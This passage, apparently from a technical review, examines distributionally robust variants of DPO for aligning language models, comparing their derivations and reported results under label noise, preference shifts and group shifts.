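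To justify the approximation, Gao and colleagues assume that the data lie in a continuous Euclidean space, that the gradient changes smoothly from point to point, and that the radius shrinks toward zero. The error is then small relative to the radius, and Kuhn and colleagues derive an error on the order of the radius squared. Neither result bounds the error tightly when the radius is fixed and the loss has sharp bends.

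Gao and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier with logistic loss and $p=1$, the worst-case loss exactly equals the average loss plus a penalty, which is the radius times the length of the weight vector. We can apply this to a simplified version of DPO in which the policy is log-linear in a fixed list of features. The margin is then $\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\cdot v$, where $v$ is the difference between the features of the two responses. If the adversary can move $v$ freely but cannot reverse labels, the worst-case loss is the ordinary DPO loss plus $\rho\beta\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|$. In this simplified model, Wasserstein robustness is an extra penalty for moving away from the reference policy. A larger $\beta$ or a shorter training run can have a similar effect, so researchers should check that neither explains an improvement before attributing it to the Wasserstein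 set.

### Wasserstein DPO

Xu and colleagues, who introduced KLDPO, also turned the gradient penalty into a training method called Wasserstein DPO, or WDPO. As they ran it, each training step treats a comparison as follows:

1. Compute its ordinary DPO loss.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the input. Tokens are integers and have no gradient, so WDPO takes it at the output of the embedding layer, which converts each token into a vector.
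3. Square the length of this gradient, multiply it by a constant $\rho_o$, and add the result to the loss.
4. Differentiate the total with respect to the model's parameters and update them. The total already contains a gradient, so this step requires a second differentiation.

Step 3 uses a squared penalty, while the formula takes a square root over the whole dataset. A root mean square over the few comparisons on one machine is noisy. Xu and colleagues justify the replacement by noting that $\sqrt x<x$ when $x>1$, so the squared penalty is an upper bound. That holds only when the mean squared gradient exceeds 1. If it is 0.01, the squared penalty is ten times weaker than the formula's.

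A squared penalty exactly equals the adversary's gain in the derivation above when the multiplier on movement is fixed at $\lambda=1/(4\rho_o)$. WDPO therefore fixes this multiplier and lets the radius vary, much as KLDPO fixes a temperature. At the paper's setting of $\rho_o=0.005$, each example moves by 0.01 times its gradient length, and the implied radius shrinks as the loss flattens.

By the chain rule, the gradient length for one comparison is $\sigma(-m)\,\|\nabla_z m\|$, where $m$ is the DPO margin. Training can reduce this length by making the margin less sensitive to the wording, which is the purpose of the method. It can also raise the margin, which lowers $\sigma(-m)$, but ordinary DPO already raises the margin.

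The penalty also leaves out the shift that motivates Xu and colleagues' methods, a difference between users' preferences and those of the training group. This shift changes labels, and a label has no gradient because it takes only two values. Gao and colleagues get their exact equivalence for classifiers by setting the distance between examples with different labels to infinity, and they note that it fails when labels are uncertain. With a finite distance, a full Wasserstein ball could include reversed labels, but the gradient penalty does not represent them. Xu and colleagues' statistical guarantee is for the full ball, so it does not cover the penalty they train with.

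### What it means for two texts to be close

The theory requires a continuous space, but text is discrete. Suppose that any two different texts are at least a distance of 1 apart. With $p=2$ and a radius of 0.1, the average squared distance moved can be at most $0.1^2 = 0.01$, so an adversary confined to real text can rewrite at most 1% of the comparisons. The gradient penalty instead corresponds to moving all the comparisons by a typical distance of 0.1, to points that don't represent any text a user could type. Halving the radius halves the penalty but cuts the fraction of comparisons that the real-text adversary can rewrite to a quarter.

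Enlarging the radius until it reaches other words can make the labels wrong. For example, the prompts "Summarize the file and include patients' names" and "Summarize the file and exclude patients' names" differ in one word, and the two words are related, so their vectors may well be close. But the better response to one prompt is the worse response to the other. An adversary that moves the first prompt to the second while keeping the label trains the model to print patients' names when the user asked it not to.

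Harmless changes can also produce large distances. Token-level distance compares two texts position by position. Adding "Please" at the front shifts every later token by one position, so a polite version of a request can be further from the original than the opposite request is. A perturbation of the embeddings keeps the number of tokens fixed, so it can't reach most paraphrases. Dong lists the possible mismatch between the transport cost and what people consider similar as a limitation of robust DPO.

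A better cost function would put paraphrases close together and reversals of meaning far apart, but building one requires a good measure of meaning, which is much of what the language model is supposed to learn. Jian and Yang suggest using token substitutions or paraphrases instead of moving embeddings. The adversary would then choose among requests that a user might type, but someone would have to check that the original preference still applies to each one.

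### Adversarial training on embeddings

Jian and Yang's own method, TPO, moves embeddings directly, a practice they trace to text classifiers from 2017. For each comparison, it finds a change to the prompt's embeddings that raises the loss, then trains the policy on the changed embeddings, leaving the two responses as they were. The reference policy also receives the changed prompt, so the margin compares two models given the same input.

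Adversarial training is closely related to the gradient penalty. Gao and colleagues identify it with the $p=\infty$ case, in which every example can move up to a fixed distance. Adversarial training evaluates the loss at the moved example, so it can account for curvature that a first-order penalty leaves out.

In their preference-shift experiments, Jian and Yang take a single step of 0.001 times the gradient. For a step this short, training at the moved point has nearly the same effect as a squared gradient penalty with a coefficient of 0.0005, a tenth of WDPO's smaller setting, but doesn't require differentiating a second time. The nominal radius may hardly matter, because the smallest one they tried allows a change of length 0.014, which the step reaches only if the gradient is longer than 14. That could explain why they found that performance improved as the radius rose from very small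 values and then leveled off.

### Tests with shifted rewards

Xu and colleagues tested both WDPO and KLDPO in three experiments. In the first, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, continued short texts that express emotions. A classifier scored each continuation for anger and fear, and the reward was a weighted mixture of the two scores. In training, anger had a weight of 0.1 and fear 0.9. The researchers then evaluated the policies on other mixtures, up to pure anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse as the weight on anger rose, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable and beat DPO on the shifted mixtures. The results were similar when the researchers multiplied the scores instead of adding them.

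This result could mean that the method is robust, or only that it learns less. A policy that has moved only slightly toward fear should lose less performance when the reward moves toward anger. Comparing the robust policies with DPO at several values of $\beta$ would help separate the two explanations.

Jian and Yang ran a similar test on two newer models, training with a weight of 0.2 on anger and testing at 0.8. They also changed the proportions of different kinds of text and replaced up to one word per prompt with a synonym. Their figures are the percentage of test pairs that each policy ordered correctly, averaged over three runs:

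| Test condition | Qwen2.5-0.5B, DPO | Qwen2.5-0.5B, WDPO | Llama-3.2-1B, DPO | Llama-3.2-1B, WDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 86.9 | 84.9 | 88.8 | 87.5 |
| New group proportions | 81.8 | 82.7 | 88.2 | 87.2 |
| Synonyms in prompts | 83.2 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| More weight on anger | 82.9 | 84.0 | 86.9 | 85.3 |
| All three changes | 82.6 | 84.2 | 87.4 | 86.7 |

On the Qwen model, WDPO lost 2 points on familiar data and gained 1 to 2 points under every shift, with the largest gain under synonyms. On the Llama model, it tied under synonyms and did worse under every other shift. Of the shifts, synonyms most closely match what the penalty is meant to handle.

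The version of TPO designed for a type of shift did not always perform best under it. On Qwen, a version that only moved prompt embeddings raised accuracy under changed preferences by 2.1 points over DPO, while a version designed for changed preferences raised it by 0.4. Smoothing the loss around each prompt seems to help generally, as other regularization does, so a gain under some shift is poor evidence that the uncertainty set contained that shift.

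Xu and colleagues' second experiment used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses on 19 attributes such as honesty and verbosity. They trained a 1B Llama model on equal mixtures of two attributes, using three different pairs, and evaluated it on four individual attributes and ArmoRM's overall score. WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five measures for all three pairs. One pair was correctness and helpfulness, which were also among the measures, so the robust methods won even on the attributes that DPO was training for. A method that gives up average performance for robustness should usually do slightly worse on those attributes. The wins on every measure suggest that DPO was poorly tuned or overtrained, and that the robust objectives corrected for it. ArmoRM produced both the training labels and the evaluation scores, so the results do not show whether people would prefer the responses.

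### The leaderboard results and their baseline

For the third experiment, Xu and colleagues generated ten responses to each prompt in the HelpSteer2 dataset, paired the response that ArmoRM scored highest with the one it scored lowest, and trained Llama models of three sizes. They evaluated the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks. The three that matter most here are IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions precisely; MATH, which contains hard competition problems; and MuSR, which requires several steps of reasoning about a story.

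KLDPO's gains look large. On the 3B model, it raised IFEval from 0.55 to 0.74 and MATH from 0.08 to 0.19. WDPO raised IFEval to 0.62 but lowered MATH to 0.06. On the 8B model, KLDPO raised MATH from 0.03 to 0.22 or 0.24, depending on the temperature, while MuSR fell from 0.44 to 0.36 or 0.34. The researchers did not run WDPO on the 8B model because of the compute it requires.

The DPO baselines are suspiciously low on MATH. The 8B model scored less than half as much as the 3B model, which itself did no better than the 1B. Jian and Yang report much higher scores for plain DPO on the same two larger models (all figures in percent):

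| | DPO, Xu and colleagues | KLDPO, Xu and colleagues | DPO, Jian and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, IFEval | 55 | 74 | 61.5 |
| 3B, MATH | 8 | 19 | 21.4 |
| 3B, MuSR | 36 | 35 | 37.5 |
| 8B, IFEval | 62 | 72–75 | 75.4 |
| 8B, MATH | 3 | 22–24 | 19.5 |
| 8B, MuSR | 44 | 34–36 | 38.0 |

Both pipelines started from the same instruction-tuned Llama models and used ArmoRM to select the best and worst responses, but their prompt datasets and training settings differed. Jian and Yang took their prompts from UltraFeedback and trained for one epoch with $\beta=0.1$ and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$. Xu and colleagues used $\beta=0.01$, a learning rate a tenth as high, and two epochs for the main comparison. With $\beta$ this low, their DPO models may have drifted far enough from the reference policy to lose abilities they started with. The 8B results fit this account. Between the second and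 fourth epochs of DPO, IFEval fell from 0.62 to 0.53, and most of the MATH subscores, already at 0.05 or below, fell further.

If so, most of KLDPO's gain on MATH comes from avoiding damage that a better-tuned DPO run also avoids. On the 8B model, KLDPO scores close to Jian and Yang's plain DPO on all three benchmarks, including MuSR. The apparent 8-to-10-point loss on MuSR may therefore be due as much to an unusually high DPO score as to KLDPO's robustness.

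The comparison does not show that Xu and colleagues' measurements are wrong or that KLDPO has no effect. With their data and settings, KLDPO produced better models than DPO on most of the benchmarks, and a method that tolerates a badly chosen $\beta$ is useful. KLDPO's 74% on IFEval for the 3B model is also well above both DPO baselines, so a weak baseline cannot account for all of that gain. Overtraining cannot explain the smaller gains at 1B either, because DPO scored 48% on IFEval after two, four and six epochs, while KLDPO reached 56%. But neither paper's leaderboard results include scores for the models before preference training, which would show directly whether DPO had damaged them.

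Jian and Yang provide a closer comparison for WDPO, because they trained it and DPO on the same data from the same 1B starting model. WDPO averaged 28.0% over the six benchmarks and DPO averaged 28.3%. WDPO trailed DPO by 3.4 points on IFEval, although Xu and colleagues had found it ahead by 1 to 4 points there. Jian and Yang were comparing WDPO with their own method and may have tuned it less carefully than its inventors did, but their results show no sign that the gradient penalty improves general ability over a sound DPO baseline.

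## Changing only the labels or rankings

Giving more weight to high-loss comparisons helps neglected users but also amplifies labeling errors. In a dataset of 1,000 comparisons, for example, a policy might order 900 correctly with a margin of 2 and have a margin of −2 on the other 100. In 50 of those 100, the labelers clicked the wrong button. The other 50 come from users who prefer long answers, which most people in the dataset dislike. All 100 pairs have the same loss, so when KLDPO at a temperature of 1 raises their share of the total weight from 10% to 45%, half of the increase goes to the mislabeled pairs.

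Repeated labels would distinguish a slip from a preference for long answers, because a second labeler would usually correct a slip, while someone who likes long answers will choose them again. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so the developer has to make assumptions about the labels instead. The methods below all leave the prompts and responses unchanged but rely on quite different assumptions.

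### Dr. DPO trusts the majority

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed Dr. DPO to protect DPO against flipped labels. They describe it as optimizing for the worst case over a KL ball around the training comparisons, which is the set that KLDPO uses. But their inner problem is

$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[h],\qquad h=\log\sigma(m)=-\ell.$$

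A high $h$ means that the policy agrees with the label, so this maximization finds the reweighting on which the policy does best. Repeating the KL derivation with $-\ell$ in place of $\ell$ gives the training loss and its gradient:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\beta'\ln\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}\Big),\qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}=\sum_i q_i\nabla\ell_i,\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}}{\sum_j e^{-\ell_j/\beta'}}.$$

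The constant $\beta'$ acts as a temperature, like KLDPO's $\tau$, but the exponent has a minus sign, so Dr. DPO lowers the weight of high-loss pairs, whereas KLDPO raises it. In the example above, with $\beta'=1$, the 100 disputed pairs get 1.5% of the weight instead of 45%. This is the optimistic, min-min approach used in robust statistics to handle corrupted records.

Wu and colleagues give an example with two pairs whose losses are 0.1 and 1.0. At $\beta'=0.1$, nearly all the weight goes to the first pair, and the total loss falls from 1.1 to 0.2. These weights cannot be the worst-case distribution the paper calls them, because a worst-case loss cannot be lower than the ordinary loss. Their generalization bound has a similar problem, because its proof drops a minus sign and bounds the log-likelihood from above. The bound therefore limits how well the policy can do under a shift, rather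 than how badly.

The method's tolerance of noise has a simpler explanation. Wu and colleagues recommend $\beta'=1$ as the default. At that setting, $e^{-\ell}$ equals $\sigma(m)$, so minimizing the loss maximizes the average probability that the policy's implied reward assigns to the labels. If labels flip at random with probability $\varepsilon$, that average becomes $\varepsilon$ plus $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times its noise-free value. The same policy maximizes both averages for any flip rate below one half, so the developer does not need to know the rate.

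The same property makes Dr. DPO discard real disagreement among labelers. When 80% of them prefer response 1, the average is $0.2+0.6\,\sigma(m)$, which keeps rising as the margin $m$ grows. DPO would stop at a margin of $\ln 4$, but Dr. DPO has no finite stopping point because it treats the other 20% of labels as errors.

### The claim that DPO is already robust

Wu and colleagues also argue that ordinary DPO contains a robust objective. This argument concerns low-quality text in the supervised stage before DPO, which produces a poor reference policy. They write the reinforcement learning objective as a search for the policy with the highest expected reward within KL radius $\eta$ of the reference, and they identify that policy with the worst-case distribution in DRO. DPO's $\beta$ is then the multiplier on the limit:

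$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]}{2\eta}}.$$

This is exact if rewards follow a normal distribution under the reference policy, and approximate for small radii otherwise. Quadrupling the radius halves $\beta$.

Their experiments support the resulting advice to lower $\beta$ when the reference policy is poor, so that the trained policy can move further from it. On movie reviews, with a reference policy trained entirely on text from an untuned GPT-2, a $\beta$ of 0.01 worked better than 0.1. On dialogues, the best $\beta$ fell as the researchers put more rejected responses into the supervised stage.

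However, this objective has no adversary. The developer chooses the policy in the ball with the highest reward, whereas an adversary would choose the one with the lowest. A smaller $\beta$ corrects for a poor reference policy but does not protect against a wrong reward. It also lets the policy move further into the region where the proxy reward rises while real quality falls.

### Assuming a flip rate

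rDPO, which Chowdhury and co-authors introduced in 2024, assumes that labels flip at random at a known rate and corrects for the resulting bias. A corrected loss $g$ has to equal the ordinary loss on average over the flips:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,g(m)+\varepsilon\,g(-m)=\ell(m).$$

For DPO, $\ell(-m)-\ell(m)=m$, and the solution is

$$g(m)=\ell(m)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

Random flips pull every observed preference toward 50%, so the correction rewards larger margins to compensate. At a flip rate of 10%, the correction turns an observed preference of 80% into 87.5%. Overestimating the rate is risky. If the developer assumes 10% and more than 90% of labelers agree on a pair, no finite margin is large enough.

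Conservative DPO (cDPO) starts from the same noise model but treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$. This adds $\varepsilon m$ to the loss and turns the 80% preference into 74%. cDPO therefore makes the model less confident than the labels, whereas the other method makes it more confident at the same assumed flip rate.

Wu and colleagues compared all of these on Anthropic's HH dataset of about 170,000 dialogues, using the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They flipped a fraction of the training labels and measured how often each policy ordered test pairs correctly. They also had GPT-4 compare the policy's responses with the ones that labelers had preferred (all figures in percent):

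| | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 61.3 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| cDPO | 63.5 | 61.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.5 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO has the best accuracy at every noise level, which is consistent with the analysis of random flips. Wu and colleagues attribute its lead with no added flips to errors already in the dataset. Real disagreement could produce the same result, because accuracy measures only how often the policy matches the recorded label, and siding with the majority maximizes that. The win rates are harder to interpret. Dr. DPO's rose by 5 points when 40% of its labels were flipped, so GPT-4's judgments must have depended on something other than how well the model had learned the labels.

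### DPO-PRO and uncertain preferences

In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue that an adversary should change only the preferences. Developers choose the prompts and generate the responses, so they understand that part of the data and can collect more of it. Preferences stay uncertain however much data developers collect, because people disagree, change their minds and make mistakes, and AI judges also make errors. An adversary that can also reweight prompts and responses may train the model for requests that hardly anyone sends.

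This argument is convincing if the developer's prompts resemble the users' prompts. If they don't, collecting more prompts from the same source will not help, and an adversary that can change only the preferences cannot add the missing topics.

Their method, DPO-PRO, needs an estimate $q$ of the probability that people prefer response 1. It can come from several annotators' votes, repeated queries to an AI judge, or a reward model's scores. The adversary may replace $q$ with any $p$ that satisfies

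$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho,$$

which is a chi-squared ball for a choice between two outcomes. The expected loss is linear in $p$, so the worst case is always at one end of the allowed range:

$$\hat p=q\pm\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The adversary picks the sign that contradicts the policy's current ordering. Once the policy favors response 1, the worst case is the lower value.

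At a radius of 0.04, the adversary can lower a 60% preference to about 50%, but a 95% preference only to about 91%. The objective equals the DPO loss plus $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\,|m|$, apart from the cutoff, so it penalizes confident policies mainly where people are divided. If the penalty is large enough, the best margin is zero and the policy keeps its original odds. Solving for that point gives

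$$q=\tfrac12\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{\rho}{1+\rho}}\Big).$$

With a radius of 0.04, DPO-PRO treats any preference below 59.8% as a tie. But it offers little help when the judge is confidently wrong, because moving a mistaken 95% preference down to 50% would take a radius above 4.

With ordinary hard labels, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the allowed range shrinks to a single point and DPO-PRO reduces exactly to DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing these labels with $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, but this gives every comparison the same uncertainty, whether the preference was close or clear.

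They tested DPO-PRO on 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. A reward model supplied the true preferences $q^*$, and the researchers trained on a noisy version, $(1-\alpha)q^*+\alpha(1-q^*)$. The table gives the percentage of responses that beat the dataset's preferred response, first according to the reward model and then according to GPT-4o-mini:

| | Reward model, α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 | GPT-4o-mini, α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
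|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

On the reward-model measures, DPO and Dr. DPO both beat DPO-PRO at $\alpha=0.3$, although Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO wins at all noise levels. DPO-PRO does win at $\alpha=0.6$, where the noise reverses the majority preference on every pair. A true preference of 90% becomes 42%, and all noisy preferences fall between 40% and 60%. At a radius of 0.1, the formula above treats everything below 65% as a tie, so the starting policy is optimal under the objective. DPO-PRO wins there by learning almost nothing from misleading data. Dr. DPO is best at $\alpha=0.3$,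 when the majority is still right, but worst at $\alpha=0.6$.

In a second experiment, Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions for allocating health workers' calls in a maternal health program. DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35.3% without noise to 63.9% at $\alpha=0.3$, while DPO's fell from 55.0% to 45.0%. Noisier labels should not nearly double a method's win rate, so these figures are weak evidence of which method is better.

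### TPO's label flips

Jian and Yang use hard labels and let the adversary flip each one with a probability of up to $\rho$. If it flips the label with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+\varepsilon m.$$

The adversary gains from flipping only when the margin is positive, and it then uses the full allowance. The worst-case loss is therefore $\ell(m)+\rho\max(m,0)$. For positive margins its slope is $-\sigma(-m)+\rho$, which reaches zero at

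$$m^*=\ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

The target margin is about 4.6 at $\rho=0.01$, about 2.2 at $\rho=0.1$, and exactly zero at $\rho=0.5$. DPO has no such target, so it keeps increasing the margin of a pair with a single label as long as training continues.

For positive margins, the worst-case loss equals the cDPO loss with $\varepsilon=\rho$. The two differ only on pairs that the policy currently orders incorrectly. On those pairs, cDPO weakens the push to correct the order, but the worst-case loss does not. Since cDPO performed almost the same as DPO in the HH accuracy tests, a label-flip set may not add much protection against random errors.

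We can compare the methods on a pair where 80% of labelers prefer response 1. The last column converts the best margin under each objective into the share of people that it implies prefer response 1:

| Method | Change to the DPO loss | Implied preference for response 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | Lower weight on high losses | 100% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | Lower weight on high losses | 94% |
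| Correction for a 10% flip rate | −0.125*m* | 87.5% |
| DPO | None | 80% |
| cDPO, 10% | +0.1*m* | 74% |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.04 | +0.08 times the size of the average preference's margin | 72% |
| TPO's label flips, radius 0.1 | +0.1*m* if *m* is positive | 72% |
| KLDPO, temperature 1 | Higher weight on high losses | 67% |

All of these methods have been called robust preference optimization, but they move the model in opposite directions from DPO. Those above DPO suit a dataset in which the 20% are mistakes, while those below it suit one in which the 20% might come from real users, or in which future users might agree with the 20%.

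TPO's set also limits the change to each label separately. The adversary may flip every label with a probability of 10%, but it may not flip a tenth of the labels with certainty. Suppose a product's new users want blunt feedback where the labelers wanted gentle feedback, so their preferences reverse on every comparison about tone and stay the same elsewhere. No radius below 1 includes that population, even if only 2% of the comparisons are about tone.

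### Three nested levels

TPO combines the label flips with its changes to prompts and groups, and the adversary can use all three allowances in full on the same comparison. Jian and Yang solve the problem from the inside out:

1. Replace each comparison's DPO loss with the label-flip loss, which needs no search.
2. Move the prompt's embeddings to raise this loss.
3. Average the losses within each group and shift weight toward the groups with the highest averages, within a total variation limit.
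4. Update the policy on the weighted loss.

On a 1B Llama model, the group step added 3.5 minutes to a DPO run, the prompt step about 10 more, and the label step about one.

The ablation uses the emotion data from the WDPO comparison. Jian and Yang divided it into six groups by clustering the text automatically, with training shares from 40% down to 3%, and made the groups equal in size for the group-shift test. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, averaged over three runs:

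| | Qwen 0.5B, no shift | Qwen 0.5B, equal groups | Qwen 0.5B, all shifts | Llama 1B, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.8 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 86.2 |
| Dr. DPO | 81.4 | 77.1 | 75.2 | 81.0 |
| WDPO | 84.1 | 78.9 | 78.8 | 84.2 |
| TPO, groups only | 77.3 | 76.8 | 76.1 | 87.0 |
| TPO, prompts only | 83.8 | 80.4 | 79.7 | 86.4 |
| TPO, labels only | 78.3 | 78.0 | 76.1 | 87.6 |
| TPO, all three | 85.1 | 81.7 | 79.9 | 87.6 |

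On Qwen, moving the prompts accounts for most of the gain, and the group step, which directly targets the worst group, does not help without a shift. On Llama, the label step alone matches the full method, and moving the prompts hardly matters. The full method's lead over DPO on Llama shrinks to 0.1 points when the groups become equal, and the method falls 0.1 points behind DPO when the preferences shift. Many of these scores vary by 1 or 2 points between runs. Jian and Yang chose the radii by average accuracy on unshifted validation data, which favors settings that work as general regularization.

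Dr. DPO does worse than plain DPO on Llama, as WDPO mostly does. Its average and worst-group accuracy are both 2 to 5 points lower in all five test conditions, probably because the benchmark has no labeling errors. A reward model chose every winner, and the researchers discarded pairs with nearly equal scores. High-loss pairs are then hard rather than mislabeled, so Dr. DPO wastes information by giving them less weight.

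When Jian and Yang did add errors, the ranking changed. They flipped 10% to 40% of the training labels for the same Llama model and used only TPO's label step. With random flips, rDPO did best, as expected when its assumption holds, and TPO was roughly level with Dr. DPO. They then flipped the pairs with the largest reward gaps instead, as a saboteur might. Dr. DPO did well while these flips were rare, and TPO did best once they were common. Dr. DPO can discount a clear-cut pair with the wrong label only if most similar pairs are labeled correctly.

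### Whole rankings

Some datasets rank several responses to each prompt, and the adversary in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* replaces the ranking. The paper uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the best response from the full list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Write $g_k$ for the implied reward, $\beta s_\theta$, of the response in position $k$. The loss of a ranking of $K$ responses is

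$$\ell_{\text{PL}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\ln\Big(\sum_{j\ge k}e^{g_j}\Big)-g_k\Big].$$

Within a total variation ball of radius $\rho$, the adversary can move a probability of $\rho$ from the observed ranking to any other, so the robust loss is $1-\rho$ times the loss of the observed ranking plus $\rho$ times the largest loss of any ranking. Ten responses have 3.6 million possible rankings, but a single sort finds the one with the largest loss. Swapping two neighboring responses so that the lower-reward one comes first keeps the higher-reward one in the pool for the next choice, which raises that term of the loss and leaves the total of the others unchanged. Repeating such swaps therefore leads to the worst ranking, which orders the responses from lowest to highest reward under the policy.

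For example, if the implied rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the ranking that agrees with the policy has a loss of 0.72 and the reverse ranking has a loss of 3.72. A radius of 0.05 adds 5% of the difference, which gives a robust loss of 0.87. With two responses, the formula becomes $\ell(m)+\rho\max(m,0)$, the same loss that Jian and Yang derive from label flips.

Total variation is a crude measure for rankings because swapping two nearly equal responses counts as large a change as reversing the whole list. The adversary therefore always chooses the reversal, although annotators swap close responses far more often. A transport distance that grew with each swap would match their errors better, though a single sort might no longer find the worst case.

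The researchers trained Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback rankings of four responses and corrupted the rankings in two ways: by exchanging the two adjacent responses with the closest scores, or by moving a lower-ranked response to the top. They measured agreement with clean rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For the 8B model:

| Training rankings | DPO | KLDPO | Plackett–Luce | Robust, radius 0.05 | Robust, radius 0.10 |
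|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Close pair exchanged in 40% | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Wrong response on top in 40% | 0.302 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong response on top in all | 0.039 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

Using the whole ranking instead of one pair helps more than robustness does in most rows. A radius of 0.05 slightly lowers performance on clean data and slightly raises it on corrupted data, while a radius of 0.10 is worse than no robustness in every row. In the last row, where every top choice in the training data was wrong, KLDPO falls below plain DPO and its ranking is no better than chance. KLDPO gave extra weight to the labels that the model fit worst. The damage is clear only at this extreme. On the 0.6B model, KLDPO still scored higher than DPO (0.263 to 0.244) when 40% of the top choices were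 wrong.

The robust loss had a larger effect when the 8B model generated its own responses during training and a reward model ranked them. With lists of two responses and no robustness, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the dataset's preferred one on 25.0% of prompts. Lengthening the lists to four lowered this to 23.8%. With a radius of 0.05 it rose to 28.9%, but it was 24.2% at a radius of 0.02 and 25.8% at 0.10. The 0.6B model did best at 0.02, so a developer would have had to tune the radius separately for each model.

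## Protecting groups that are known in advance

Developers who know which group each comparison came from can allow the adversary to reweight only whole groups, which prevents it from singling out mislabeled pairs. The groups may be annotator populations, countries, or topics such as chemistry and tenancy law. To emphasize Egyptian annotators, for example, the adversary has to raise the weight of all their comparisons equally. If 5% of their labels are wrong, those labels keep 5% of the group's weight.

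### A maximum over groups

Let $P_1,\dots,P_K$ be the distributions of comparisons in the $K$ groups, and let $L_g$ be the model's average loss in group $g$. The uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups:

$$\mathcal{U}=\Big\{\sum_g q_gP_g:\;q_g\ge0,\;\sum_g q_g=1\Big\},\qquad \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\max_g L_g.$$

The worst mixture always puts all its weight on a single group, because moving weight from a group with a smaller loss to one with a larger loss raises the total. This set has no radius to limit how far the weights can move, so a group that supplies 1% of the data can receive all the weight, as in the earlier two-group example at $w=1$.

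*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied this objective, called Group DRO, to classifiers that had learned misleading shortcuts. For one dataset, the researchers placed photographed birds on new backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary classifier was right on 97.3% of all test images but only 60.0% of those in its worst group.

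Reweighting groups makes little difference once a large network has fit every training example, because every group's loss is then near zero. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, ordinary training and Group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group. With early stopping, Group DRO reached 88.3% and ordinary training 25.0%, though Group DRO's average accuracy was 2.8 points lower.

Those photographs have correct labels, so a perfect classifier would work for every group. But in preference data, two groups may want opposite responses to the same prompt, and a policy that answers everyone alike cannot satisfy both.

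### Two rounds of the weight update

If training jumped to whichever group was worst at each step, it could swing back and forth between groups. Group DRO instead keeps a weight for each group and adjusts it gradually, with a step size $\eta$:

$$q_g\;\leftarrow\;\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{\eta L_j}}.$$

Suppose that two groups start with equal weights, that $\eta=1$, and that their losses are 0.40 and 0.90. The update multiplies the weights by $e^{0.40}=1.49$ and $e^{0.90}=2.46$, which gives 0.746 and 1.230, and then rescales them to sum to one. The policy takes a gradient step with the new weights, which improves group B's loss to 0.70 and worsens group A's to 0.50. The second round repeats the calculation from there:

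| | Loss, A | Loss, B | New weight, A | New weight, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Round 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The weights depend on each group's accumulated loss, which is 0.90 for A and 1.60 for B, so B's weight is $e^{0.70}$, or about 2, times A's. Group B therefore keeps gaining weight even after the gap narrows, and A regains weight only when its loss is higher than B's. If training cannot bring B's loss below A's, B's weight approaches one.

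### Group Robust Preference Optimization

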